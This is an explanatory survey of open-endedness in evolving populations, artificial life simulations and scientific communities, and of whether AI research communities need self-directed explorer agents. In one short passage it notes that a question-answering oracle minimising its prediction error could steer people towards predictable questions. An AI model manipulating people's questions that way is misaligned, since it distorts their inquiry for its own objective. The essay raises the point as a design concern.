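# Open-endedness as a property of populations and institutions

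## What it means for a population or an institution to be open-ended

Open-endedness is the property of a system that keeps producing new things instead of settling into a fixed state or repeating itself. The term comes from artificial life, a field that studies life by building life-like systems in software, hardware and chemistry, and the standard example is biological evolution. There is no agreed definition. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) lists several from the 1990s and 2000s. One requires that complexity can increase indefinitely, another requires a continuing supply of new adaptations to new challenges, and a third requires only that new forms keep appearing and evolution does not stop at some optimum. All of them describe the process as a whole rather than its individual members, such as organisms, which feed, avoid predators and reproduce without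 a plan for the tree of life.

Scientists plan, sometimes decades ahead, but none of them decides what chemistry will be about in fifty years. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) gives the simpler example of a Sumerian scribe who ran a grain accounting system without understanding what it did for the economy as a whole.

In each case the population or institution as a whole does something that no member does or intends. A research community made up largely of AI systems might work the same way. Its AI members could all be bounded tools, which do an assigned task and stop, while people choose among the results. But such a community might stop producing new ideas unless some of its AI members were explorers, which choose their own questions and pursue them over time. Whether the community needs explorers affects what kinds of AI systems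 people have to build and how much independence those systems need.

### Novelty and learnability

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from Google DeepMind, defines open-endedness broadly enough to cover evolution, laboratories and software. A system S produces a sequence of artifacts, X₁, X₂ and so on, which can be organisms, papers, proofs or game strategies. An observer O looks at them in order. After the first t artifacts, the observer uses a statistical model of the system to predict a later artifact, X_T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures the prediction's error, and E[ℓ(t, T)] is the average loss over whatever is random in the system. The system is open-ended for O if and only if two conditions hold.

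Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

Learnability: for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

The novelty condition holds the observer's knowledge fixed at time t and requires that, however hard an artifact is to predict, a harder one comes later. The learnability condition holds the artifact X_T fixed and requires that every further artifact the observer sees makes X_T easier to predict. Physics is a rough illustration. A student who knows only Newtonian mechanics will find Maxwell's equations hard to predict, quantum mechanics harder and present-day particle physics harder still, but studying each stage makes the next easier to predict.

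A television that shows only random noise illustrates why both conditions are necessary. Suppose every frame comes from the same uniform distribution. An observer can learn that distribution better and better, so the noise is learnable. But frame one million is exactly as hard to predict as frame one thousand, so later frames do not have a higher expected loss and the noise is not novel. The remaining uncertainty is pure chance, which no amount of study removes. Now suppose someone occasionally switches the television to another distribution, picked arbitrarily. Each switch may surprise the observer, but the old channels carry no information about the next one, so a longer history does not help the observer predict it. This second television can offer novelty without learnability. Neither television is open-ended, although a naive count of "things not seen before" would classify both as open-ended.

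Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse cannot learn from the designs, a student of aerospace engineering can, and an alien with vast knowledge of the subject finds nothing new in them. The observer has to fix the loss measure in advance, without knowledge of the system. Otherwise, the observer could judge any system open-ended by ignoring its output and inventing something more interesting. The time horizon matters too. AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion task variants, kept showing observers new abilities for about a month of training and then began to level off. Calling it open-ended over a month is a weaker claim than calling it open-ended without qualification, but a more useful one. The learnability condition, taken literally, is too strict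 for any real institution, since one misleading paper in the record would violate it. Hughes and colleagues suggest a looser version, which requires only that added history be unlikely to make prediction worse.

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that a system can satisfy both conditions and get no better at anything. For each level of expected reward, they instead compute the least information about the environment that an agent needs to reach it. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep that quantity growing in proportion to time. A finite row of slot machines fails this test however long a gambler plays, because identifying the best machine takes only a fixed amount of information. The objection is sound, and it is a reason not to read "open-ended" as "making progress". Their definition is hard to apply to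 science, though, because it requires a reward that everyone agrees on. The definition of Hughes and colleagues doesn't require one, so it is the better starting point for populations and institutions.

### Where the novelty comes from

The formal definition treats the system S as a black box that produces artifacts. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a research laboratory, where the papers are the artifacts and a student at another laboratory is the observer. A director with a thirty-year plan, one exceptional postdoc, or two hundred competent people following up anomalies in one another's results could in principle produce the same series of papers, and the student would judge the laboratory the same way in each case. The definition applies to a system and its observer, and does not specify where inside the system the novelty arises.

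It also doesn't specify what counts as part of the system. A community of AI tools and human selectors might meet both conditions only if the people are included. Anyone who claims that "the AI" in such a community is open-ended therefore needs to say whether they are counting the people.

Evolution works without a plan by producing different candidates (variation), choosing among them (selection) and keeping the chosen ones (retention). The psychologist Donald Campbell applied this scheme to creative thought in 1960 and later to knowledge in general. *Induction, Popper, and machine learning* (2021) treats biological evolution and Karl Popper's account of science, in which bold conjectures face attempts at refutation, as two instances of Campbell's scheme. In the version William James proposed in 1880, society adopts or rejects gifted individuals, whereas in Campbell's it adopts or rejects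 ideas. The difference matters in a community of AI systems, where a designer can keep a result and discard the system that produced it.

The selector is whoever or whatever does the choosing. It can be a funder, a journal editor, a customer or an automatic test, and some systems have none. *Evolutionary Systems Thinking* (2026) describes a simulation in which random interactions build structures. The more stable structures last longer and so become more numerous, which biases what forms next. Selection pressure appears even though the program has no selection rule and no objective. According to the paper, this falls short of open-ended evolution in the strong sense.

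POET, a program that Hughes and colleagues use as an example, shows the division of labour in software. It trains a population of agents, each paired with a simulated terrain. A mutation step alters the terrains slightly, a selection step favours terrains that separate good agents from bad ones, and the program occasionally moves an agent to a terrain it was not trained on. Agents eventually cross terrains that they could not learn to cross through direct training, because they can build on skills learned on other terrains. The agents do not pick their own terrains. The mutations provide novelty, and keeping them small makes the new terrains learnable. POET also has a limit, because nothing new is left once its agents can cross every terrain that its encoding can express.

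A standing criticism of the whole scheme, made by Gabora (2014) in *Why Blind-Variation Selective-Retention is an Inappropriate Explanatory Framework for Creativity*, is that variation and selection explain adaptive change only where nothing steers the production of candidates towards good ones. Human inventors do steer it, and so do language models, which propose changes that already make sense. The scheme is therefore safer as a way to track who varies, selects and retains than as a theory of where good ideas come from. A bounded tool supplies variation on request. An explorer also chooses what to vary, and does some selecting before anyone else sees a result. Institutions usually handle retention, through their archives, textbooks and code libraries. Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) argue in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, on rather speculative grounds, that coupling finite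 agents is not enough for open-endedness without a lasting external memory.

### From superhuman AI to a single open-ended AI

Hughes and colleagues use their definition to argue that any artificial superhuman intelligence must be open-ended. Such an intelligence can, by definition, accomplish a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. People and societies accumulate knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, so a system that surpasses them must be capable of it too. Their second argument is that training on a fixed body of data is not enough. A model trained this way will eventually stop being novel to an observer who can model the data. Fixed data is also unlikely to teach open-ended discovery, because people seldom record neatly how ideas develop and inventions arise. The system will have to keep generating its own data by proposing hypotheses, testing them against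 evidence and building on what survives.

The first argument depends on what counts as a task. A machine could beat every human on a long, fixed list of tasks and produce nothing new afterwards, so the conclusion follows only if the list includes repeated discovery. If it does, the argument is hard to fault, but it is also close to being true by definition.

The second argument concerns the models of 2024, but developers now add long phases of reinforcement learning and let models search at length before they answer. AI systems have since produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many formalised in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) cite that work but still class AI's achievements so far, including new theorems, as mostly exploration within conceptual spaces that people provided.

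The argument that superhuman AI must be open-ended does not show that any single AI must be. It is easy to assume this without noticing because the dominant framework in AI, as *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) observes, treats general intelligence as a property of one system. Genewein and colleagues set the bar for superintelligence at reliably outperforming tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years, and they deliberately avoid a sharp line between individuals and collectives. On their account, a very large group of human-level systems might clear the bar even if none of its members was a vastly superhuman genius. They leave open which kinds of problems this would work for.

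Evans and colleagues go further and expect advances in machine intelligence to come from richer social systems instead of one colossal mind. Early evidence from AI societies is less encouraging. *Superminds Test* (2026) examined MoltBook, a social network for AI agents, and found that the society did not outperform individual frontier models on complex reasoning and seldom combined information that different agents held. Most posts got no reply. This result comes from one badly connected society, so it does not show that collectives of AI systems cannot work. It does show that a group of capable members may not be capable as a collective. Similarly, a collective can be open-ended even if its members are not.

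The best argument that explorers are needed after all is that selectors can undervalue new concepts. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) calls this problem the verifier gap. Much of the value of a concept such as entropy or the gene comes from questions that nobody could ask before the concept existed, so a standard set beforehand will tend to undervalue it. Human science partly avoids this problem because many researchers follow their curiosity in directions that look poor by current standards, and the community learns later which of them proved fruitful. Cao and Yang want AI to have an equivalent, "exploratory populations" that keep apparently useless ideas for long enough. This remedy is a property of a population, but the researchers in their example are explorers. The two sides disagree about whether bounded tools could do the same work, given selectors patient enough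 to keep odd results and varied enough to disagree about them. If the patience and the odd questions all come from people, the community may well be open-ended while its AI members contribute none of the open-endedness.

### Three questions to keep apart

Much of the confusion in this area comes from treating three questions as one. The first is whether the collective is open-ended, for a stated observer and time horizon. The second is whether any member is open-ended when considered alone. *A Matter of Time* (2026) sets a demanding standard for this, requiring that an agent be able to change the variables and rules by which it judges what is relevant. An agent that only adjusts itself within an established repertoire is merely adaptive. The third question is whether any member, or the collective itself, has goals.

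Whether a system is open-ended, whether its members are, and whether it has goals are separate questions. Organisms pursue food and mates, but evolution as a whole has no goal, and only the whole is open-ended over geological time. In science, at least some members are plausibly open-ended on their own. Hughes and colleagues count a person who has a series of insights, each building on the last, as an open-ended system that observes itself. AlphaGo, a program that improved at the board game Go by playing against itself, was a single system with one goal, which people gave it, and it was open-ended for human experts. A firm can have goals without being open-ended, since it can produce nothing new for decades.

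Calling a system a "tool" also does not establish that it has no goals. Genewein and colleagues discuss oracles, which answer questions and pursue no aims of their own, and note that an oracle in a lasting world still affects that world through its answers. An oracle that only minimises its future prediction errors has an incentive to steer people towards questions with predictable answers. Designers who use only bounded tools therefore still have to show that the tools are bounded.

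The order of decisions matters to anyone designing such a community or judging a claim about one. The first decision is how to test for open-endedness, which means choosing the artifacts, the observer, the period, and which measures to use from those that artificial life researchers have devised for evolving populations. It then helps to know how far discoveries depend on particular discoverers, because that affects how much purpose each member needs. The next decisions are how many members to have, how well they must learn from one another, and which of them should see one another's results. Someone must then decide who selects among the results, and whether people could do this by choosing among the outputs of bounded tools, as in Eric Drexler's proposal for AI services. The answers can be checked against the research communities that people have already built from AI agents. The design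 must be definite before anyone can ask whether the whole community has become a group agent with goals of its own and, if it has, where the risk lies.

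## Measuring whether a population keeps producing new things

Since about 1990, artificial life researchers have tried to build populations of programs that evolve without end. The early systems quickly produced surprising organisms, then mostly variations on them. A population can keep changing long after it stops producing new kinds of organisms, so the researchers also needed tests to distinguish continued novelty from mere change.

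### Tierra and Avida

The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra in 1990. Its organisms are short machine-code programs that live in a simulated computer's memory and copy themselves into free space there. Memory serves as territory and processor time as energy. Bit flips and copying errors cause mutations, and when memory fills up, a routine deletes the oldest and most error-prone programs. Ray wrote only the first organism, which had 80 instructions, and set no goal beyond survival. Parasites of 45 instructions soon evolved. They had lost the code for copying themselves and ran their neighbours' instead. Resistant hosts followed, and then hyperparasites that captured the parasites' processor time. Later evolution produced many new sequences of instructions but few new ways of living.

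Avida, which Christoph Adami, Titus Brown and Charles Ofria began in 1993, gives each program its own protected memory. Experimenters can reward a program with extra processor time for carrying out logical operations. In 2003 Richard Lenski, Ofria, Robert Pennock and Adami rewarded nine operations, and the hardest one evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When they rewarded only the hardest, it evolved in none of 50, because it had built on the simpler operations. But the experimenters had chosen which operations to reward, so a population that mastered all nine would get no extra processor time for evolving another.

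### Evolutionary activity statistics

The most widely used test comes from Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*. It rests on the idea that an innovation matters if it persists and stays in use. The researcher first decides what to count as a component, which might be a gene, a whole genotype or a family of species. Each component i then gets a counter, aᵢ(t), which rises by one for every time step in which the component exists. A component that disappears drops out of the sums. Four statistics follow:

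- Diversity, D(t), is the number of components present at time t.
- Total activity, A(t) = Σ aᵢ(t), adds up their counters.
- Mean activity is A(t) / D(t).
- New activity adds up only the counters that lie in a narrow band, from a₀ to a₁, and divides by D(t). The band starts where a component has lasted long enough to have probably proved useful, and it ends low enough to leave out old, established components.

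Suppose a population has genes P and Q at step 1. Q disappears after step 2, R appears at step 3 and S at step 5. At step 5 the counters are 5 for P, 3 for R and 1 for S, so diversity is 3, total activity is 9 and mean activity is 3. If the band runs from 3 to 4, only R's counter falls inside it, and new activity is 3/3 = 1. Suppose P, R and S then survive to step 10 and no new genes appear. Total activity still rises to 24 and mean activity to 8, but new activity falls to zero.

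To place the band, the researcher needs to know how long a useless component can last by luck. Bedau and colleagues therefore ran a "neutral shadow" beside each simulation. The shadow has the same mutation rate, and its births and deaths happen at the same moments, but it picks the parents and the victims at random. They set the band around the level of activity that was equally likely in the simulation and in its shadow, and counted only activity beyond the shadow's as adaptive. The long-term trends then sort systems into classes:

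| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive activity | bounded | zero | zero | every neutral shadow |
| 2: bounded activity | bounded | positive | bounded | Echo at moderate mutation rates |
| 3: unbounded activity | unbounded | positive | bounded | the fossil record |

Echo is John Holland's simulation of agents that fight, trade and mate. At very low or very high mutation rates, it did no better than its shadow. At moderate rates, with frequent interaction, it kept producing adaptive innovations, but its diversity stayed below a limit. Bedau and colleagues compared Echo with two fossil data sets, one of 7,111 families from all kingdoms and one of 3,358 families of marine animals. Diversity in both kept growing despite mass extinctions. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* reports that Tierra also fell short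 of the unbounded class.

The comparison has weak points. The fossil record has no shadow, so Bedau and colleagues assumed that any family that left fossils had adaptive value. Recent fossils are also more plentiful than old ones, which exaggerates the growth in diversity. They call a statistic "unbounded" only if its highest value so far, divided by the elapsed time, stays above zero as time goes to infinity. The statistic must therefore grow at least in proportion to time, and no finite run can prove that it will.

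### Geb and the repaired test

In *Passing the ALife test* (2001), Alastair Channon reported that his simulation Geb was the first self-contained artificial system to reach the unbounded class. Geb holds at most 400 agents on a grid. Each has a neural network that grows according to its genes, and the agents turn, move, mate and kill. Geb has no fitness function, so all selection comes from what the agents do to one another. A typical run lasted six million steps and included more than 580 million reproductions. Diversity stayed bounded, because a world that small has room for only one or two species. But mean activity kept growing far above the shadow's, and new activity stayed positive. Bedau and colleagues had noted in a footnote that they had never observed this combination.

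Channon then identified two faults in the test. A shadow that runs for millions of steps drifts so far from the real population that it no longer shows what would happen there by chance. Also, when diversity is bounded, a single component that survives forever raises mean activity without limit. Channon recommended the median instead, and by that measure Geb's advantage over its shadow appeared to be bounded.

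Channon's repair, published in 2006 in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, resets the shadow to match the real population every thousand steps and makes the correction one component at a time. A component gains a point whenever it is present in the real run but missing from the shadow, and loses a point in the opposite case. A gene present in 1,000 snapshots of the real run and 990 of the shadow therefore scores only 10. Geb passed this version too, with unbounded median activity, although 3 of the 20 runs died out and 2 stagnated.

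In 2024, Channon noted in *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* that Geb was still the only self-contained artificial system to have passed. Other researchers had tried and failed to trick the repaired test with deliberately unlifelike systems, which is good evidence that the test is sound. Geb itself is less satisfying, because observers can soon no longer see what its later agents are doing. According to Packard, Bedau and colleagues in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019), the complexity of Geb's most complex individuals also grows only logarithmically with the size of the world and of the networks, so each tenfold enlargement adds about the same amount.

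A test of another simulation shows how much the correction for luck matters. In *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, De Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) studied simulated creatures that eat one another, and counted each value of an inherited trait, such as a speed of 3, as a component. Before the correction, total activity appeared to grow without limit in 8 of 20 runs. After it, total and median activity were bounded in all 20, and new activity was almost always zero. They judged the curves by eye, and acknowledge that the system might do better if the components were species instead of genes.

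### Different kinds of novelty

A program that endlessly produces new entities can be dull if, as in an example from Packard and colleagues, the entities all differ but are statistically much the same. Activity statistics screen out novelty that has no adaptive value. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) defends these statistics as the best available test but notes that they cannot distinguish innovations that build on earlier ones from those that do not. In *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025) point out that the statistics also miss cases where a component acquires a new function.

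*The MODES Toolbox* (Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, 2019) offers four separate measures instead of a single classification. It first discards components whose lineages soon die out, then measures the rest for change since the last check, novelty compared with the whole history of the run, the complexity of the most complex component, and ecological diversity. A population that cycles through old forms will score on change but not on novelty. The toolbox is easier to apply than a shadow, but Channon objects that its filter does not remove lineages that persist by luck.

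Novelty also differs in how much it forces an observer to rethink. Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, distinguishes three kinds of open-endedness by the kind of novelty that keeps appearing:

- Exploratory novelty fits the observer's existing description of the system, like a new species with a different number of vertebrae.
- Expansive novelty requires a new description built from familiar concepts. Legs, in a simulated world where creatures had only slithered, would be an example.
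- Transformational novelty requires a new concept, as the first winged flight or the first eyes did.

In medicine the equivalents might be a new dose of a known drug, a new drug, and the germ theory of disease. Taylor counts even endless exploratory novelty as open-ended, since a finite space of possibilities can be too large to exhaust in the lifetime of the universe. A research community could meet that standard with new doses alone, so anyone who claims open-endedness should say which kind they mean.

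Lenski's long-running experiment with bacteria shows why improvement is also different from novelty. In 1988 he started twelve populations of *E. coli* from one ancestor. Every day his laboratory moves one per cent of each population into fresh glucose medium, and it regularly freezes samples so that later bacteria can compete against their ancestors. In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski compared two curves for fitness over 50,000 generations, one that levels off at a ceiling and a power law, which rises ever more slowly but has no ceiling. The power law fitted better, and when fitted to only the first 20,000 generations, it also predicted the later measurements well.

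Even in a constant environment, adaptation had no visible limit. But bacteria can raise their fitness for a very long time by refining what they already do. The clearest new ability, feeding on citrate in the presence of oxygen, appeared in one of the twelve populations, after some 31,000 generations. Bedau and colleagues had guessed that limited space and time might keep bacteria in a laboratory vessel in the bounded class. The fitness curve does not refute that guess, because it does not measure innovation. It would even count as "bounded" under their definition, since fitness grows much more slowly than in proportion to time.

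### Why simulations stall

According to some explanations, populations stop producing new things because selection favors a fixed target, and a population that has met it has nothing left to gain. Channon quotes Stout and Spector, who tried to trick his test and concluded that a system needs selection pressure that always favors something new but also keeps old innovations useful. Meeting one of these requirements makes it harder to meet the other.

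Others blame the structure of the ecosystem. In *Diversity Evolution*, Standish found that the number of species in his simulated ecology and the density of links between them limit each other, so diversity can grow without bound only if the food web keeps getting sparser. A simpler possibility is that the simulated world fills up.

Taylor attributes much of the problem to the building blocks. He argues that the usual Darwinian ingredients account only for exploratory open-endedness, and that the other two kinds depend on what organisms are made of and on the laws of their world, which determine, for example, whether a part can take on a function in a second domain. Many of the proteins that make the lens of the eye transparent began as enzymes. They could take on this second role because real proteins have optical as well as chemical properties, whereas a simulated part has only the properties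 its programmer gave it.

These explanations are compatible, and few experiments have separated them. The best-known attempt to say what a system needs came from Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley in 2014, who proposed four necessary conditions:

1. Individuals must meet some non-trivial minimal criterion before they can reproduce.
2. New individuals create new ways of meeting that criterion.
3. Individuals make their own decisions about how and where they interact with the world.
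4. The size and complexity of individuals have no limit in principle.

Chromaria is a simulated world built to study the conditions for open-ended evolution. Its creatures can reproduce only after settling on a spot whose colours match their own. Settled creatures become part of the landscape, so each new pattern gives later creatures another place to settle.

The third condition bears on whether a research community needs explorers, but it is easier to meet than it may seem. A creature in Chromaria "decides" through a neural network that steers it according to what it senses, and it has no long-term aim. The condition rules out an experimenter who assigns every individual its place. A bounded tool that is given both its question and its reading list would fail it, while one that chose which earlier results to consult might pass in a weak sense. The condition may not be necessary, since POET's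 agents acquired new skills without choosing their own terrains.

### Three recent systems

*Hash Chemistry* (Horiguchi and Sayama, 2026) reviews a family of models that address the limit on building blocks by letting simple elements combine into groups of any size. A hash function, which turns any input into an arbitrary but repeatable number, gives every group a score. Larger groups have far more possible arrangements, so there may always be a better-scoring variant among groups one size larger.

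The versions failed in different ways. The original was slow, and its growth in complexity stayed somewhat bounded. A version without space kept adapting and its groups kept growing, but strong selection wiped out diversity. A version on a grid showed no meaningful adaptation until the designers gave each group an explicit identity as a connected pattern of cells. That change produced growth, diversity and ecological interaction together. Horiguchi and Sayama then limited how far apart competitors could be, and sometimes scored a pattern jointly with its opponent. Global competition with individual scores usually left one dominant type. When every contest used joint scores, patterns stayed small. Variety was greatest when about 40 per cent of contests used them. These results are good evidence that limited possibilities are one cause of stalling, but "complexity" here mostly means size, and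 each of these runs lasted only 2,000 steps. In much larger worlds, patterns sometimes entered a runaway regime in which they won through size alone.

*Genesis* (Sharma, 2026), by contrast, describes a system without a fitness function. Agents survive by meeting physical constraints, such as energy needs that rise with genome length. A regulator adjusts the constraints to keep 70 to 90 per cent of the population viable, and an archive reintroduces old genotypes when novelty runs low. Sharma calls a run "sustained" if its median genetic activity is at least 0.1, meaning that about a tenth of the changes to the genome last more than 500 generations. Seven of 12 runs reached that threshold. Without either the regulator or the archive, more than 90 per cent of runs failed, so sustained activity depended on mechanisms that the designer had built in.

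Sharma counts growth as open-ended only if the organisms' complexity keeps rising. No run has met this criterion. In all seven sustained runs, complexity levelled off between 140 and 155 on a scale based on how far a description of the organism can be compressed.

Sharma next let agents release a lasting chemical into their surroundings, to test whether reshaping the environment would break the plateau. In a sham version, agents incurred the penalty for releasing the chemical but no chemical appeared, which separated the chemical's effect from the penalty's. After 50,000 generations in each of 20 runs, the complexity of the agents' behaviour was zero in both versions. This limits what the result shows, because a population with more complex behaviour might have made some use of the chemical.

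*TerraLingua* (2026) replaces simple agents with language models. Twenty agents, all running on the same model, start on a grid of 50 by 50 cells, where they must find food, can reproduce, and die after at most 100 steps. They can also write texts, called artefacts, that stay on the grid for others to read, edit or destroy. Since the model never changes, any cumulative change must happen in these artefacts. In one run, orders to report to a "command hub" provoked manifestos for free collaboration, and then new orders that threatened destruction. A separate language model reads the logs afterwards, scores each artefact's novelty against earlier ones and traces which earlier artefacts it built on.

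The results, which average five runs per condition, do not support the idea that more encouragement or more resources bring more invention:

| Condition | Steps survived | Artefacts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: scarce food, minimal guidance | 1,671 | 5.31 |
| Instructions to be creative | 108 | 9.62 |
| No motivation beyond the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.33 |
| Longer memory | 755 | 2.84 |
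| Plentiful food and longer memory | 419 | 3.70 |
| Artefacts that nobody can read | 2,251 | 3.29 |

Agents told to be creative wrote a great deal, neglected to forage and soon died out. Populations whose members could not read one another's artefacts lasted longest, but each agent wrote less than in the standard condition, and aggression was higher. The comparison suggests that shared records stimulate further work, but it does not establish open-endedness, because no run went beyond 3,000 steps, there was no neutral shadow, and a count of texts is not a count of new ideas. For example, a manifesto against central command may be the first on the grid, but an observer who has read political pamphlets will already know the idea.

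### What a builder should measure

The builder of a research community has to choose which components to track before collecting data, such as methods, lemmas, data sets or pieces of code. A component should count as present only while members are using it, because a complete archive never loses anything and its total activity will rise forever. Counting at more than one level also helps, because statistics on methods may miss the birth of a new discipline. However, Bedau and colleagues expect large innovations to leave traces at lower levels, as the origin of multicellular life would in a count of cell types.

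When the members are AI systems, the builder can run a neutral shadow, which is a copy of the community that keeps the same number of results but chooses them at random and is reset at regular intervals. The useful measures are then new activity, median activity above the shadow's, diversity, and some measure of complexity. None of these should also serve as the reward. In *Evolving Many Worlds*, Berdica, Foerster and colleagues (2026) kept simulated worlds lively by selecting for novelty and visual diversity. This is a reasonable way to run such a system, but high scores on those measures are then weak evidence of open-endedness, because the worlds were selected for them.

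Berdica and colleagues also report that, without that pressure, their worlds tend to become frozen patterns, structureless noise, or a monoculture in which one type occupies everything. In a stalled research community, the equivalents might be unchanging methods, unrelated results that nobody builds on, or a single approach that crowds out the rest. Less obvious signs of stalling are total output that rises while new activity stays near zero, change that continues without producing anything new, and complexity that levels off at the same point in every run.

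When a plateau appears, the builder can enlarge the community or its computing budget. If the plateau rises accordingly, the system had probably filled the space available to it; if it doesn't move, the cause more likely lies in the building blocks or in selection. A sham condition, in which members publish as usual but cannot read one another's results, tests whether sharing results contributes anything. Channon's list of self-contained systems excludes those with continuing human input, such as the economy, so it would also exclude a community with human selectors. To learn what the AI members of such a community contribute, the builder would have to replace the people's choices with a fixed rule for a while and see whether new activity continues.

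## Testing whether a discovery depended on its discoverer

A community can pass every test of open-endedness even if all its novelty comes from one exceptional member. Activity statistics measure what the community produced, but not what it would have produced without that member. Independent discoveries in history provide a partial test. If two people make the same discovery without any contact, it would still have been made had either one been absent. Sociologists call such a discovery a multiple, and they call a discovery that only one person or group ever made a singleton. If most discoveries are multiples, a community can do without any particular explorer, though it may still need some explorers.

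### The record of repeated discoveries

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. According to Kelly (2010), they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. Five men had a claim to the steamboat, and at least six claimed to have applied electricity to the railway. Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor, although nobody can know it in advance.

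Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further in 1961, proposing that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" and that singletons are the cases that need special explanation. One of his examples, retold in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, is the eighteenth-century physicist Henry Cavendish, who left unpublished many discoveries that other scientists later made without knowing of his work. Merton also argued that scientists often drop a problem when a rival publishes first, so a would-be multiple enters the record as a singleton. Merton (1963) noted that historians, inventors, lawyers and Marxists had all pointed out the pattern of multiple discovery "time and again".

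On this view, exceptional scientists still matter because each can make discoveries that would otherwise take several people. Merton went through some 400 of Lord Kelvin's papers and found 32 discoveries that other people had also made. Thirty other scientists, some as eminent as Kelvin, had made those 32 discoveries between them. Without Kelvin, the same results would have come more slowly and from more people.

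Merton's hypothesis is hard to refute, however, because few historical records could contradict it. A repeated discovery counts as evidence for it, and an unrepeated one can be explained as a discovery that others would also have made if it had not been published first.

Patent law rests on the opposite idea, that a lone inventor can solve problems that stump the experts. *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (Lemley, 2011) compares this idea with the histories of famous inventions. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on the same day as Elisha Gray, before he had a working telephone. One historian counts eight inventors of the steamboat, and people remember Robert Fulton mainly because he obtained a broad patent, decades after others had made their claims. James Watt contributed a particular implementation of the steam engine, which others were already working on. Lemley also cites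 evidence that 90 to 98 per cent of modern patent lawsuits are against independent inventors rather than copiers.

Lemley attributes simultaneous invention to circumstances that inventors share. New consumer demand sets many people to work on the same problem, and a cheaper battery makes the same portable devices practical for all of them. Most inventions extend an existing one by a small step, and physics allows only certain solutions. Lemley also cites the economic historian Joel Mokyr's point that simultaneous invention becomes more common as more people gain access to the same knowledge. This last cause matters most for AI systems, which may all be trained on much the same text.

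### How many repeats chance alone produces

A list of multiples does not show how common multiples are, because it leaves out the discoveries that only one person made and those that nobody made. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested a way to estimate both. In his model, 1,000 blindfolded people each reach up and grab at random for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. The chance that one person misses a given apple is 0.999, so the chance that everyone misses it is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.37.

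When there are many attempts and each has a small chance of success, the number of times k that people make a given discovery follows the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

Here μ is the average number of times that people make each possible discovery, including those that nobody makes. For the apples μ is 1, and Price compared the result with Merton's tally of 264 multiples:

| Times people make the discovery | Share when μ = 1 | Expected number out of 1,000 | Merton's tally |
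|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | 368 | unknown |
| 1 | 36.8% | 368 | unknown |
| 2 | 18.4% | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 6.1% | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 1.5% | 15 | 17 |
| 5 or more | 0.4% | 4 | 17 |

In the model, no discovery is more ready to be made than any other, and people search without knowing where to look. They miss 37 per cent of the possible discoveries, make 37 per cent once and make 26 per cent more than once. Chance alone therefore produces many multiples, so a long list of them is not evidence that each discovery was inevitable.

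The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton made this argument in 1979 with a larger list of 579 multiples. A mean of about 0.8 discoverers per possible discovery fitted best. It predicted 435 pairs and 116 triples, and the list contained 449 and 104. With that mean, people miss 45 per cent of possible discoveries, and about two-thirds of those they make have only one discoverer. If discoveries were inevitable, the mean would have to be much higher. With a mean of 5, people would miss fewer than one in a hundred, and the typical discovery would have four or five discoverers, a pattern that no list shows.

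The model also gives the chance that a discovery depended on its discoverer. If one of the apple pickers is removed, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of the other 999 picked the same apple, and a 37 per cent chance that the apple would have stayed on the tree. With an average of three pickers per apple, the chance that it would have stayed there falls to 5 per cent, so a community can depend less on any one member by having more people try each problem.

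The fit to the historical lists is only moderate evidence for the model, since many other distributions also fall away quickly. The model clearly fails in the last row of the table, where it predicts 4 discoveries made by five or more people and the lists contain 17. This is probably because some problems attract far more people than others. Suppose half of the possible discoveries have a mean of 1.8 discoverers and the other half a mean of 0.2, so that the overall mean is still 1. The share with more than one discoverer rises only from 26 to 28 per cent, but the share that everyone misses rises from 37 to 49 per cent. In the neglected half, removing a discoverer loses the discovery 82 per cent of the time. Multiples can therefore be common in popular fields even if discoveries everywhere else depend strongly on individuals, and a community would most want explorers to work on the unpopular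 problems.

### Different discoveries under one name

The count also depends on which discoveries are treated as the same. IPBiz's *Do simultanous inventors benefit society equally?* (2016) objects that Lemley assumes without argument that simultaneous inventors had the same invention, and so could have replaced one another. The integrated circuit, one of the cases in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, supports the objection. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both sought patents on it in 1959. Kilby's version joined its components with fine wires attached by hand, while Noyce's had metal connections laid down on the silicon, which suited mass production. The integrated circuit has two inventors if it is defined as a circuit in one piece of semiconductor, but may have only one if the definition requires that it can be mass-produced.

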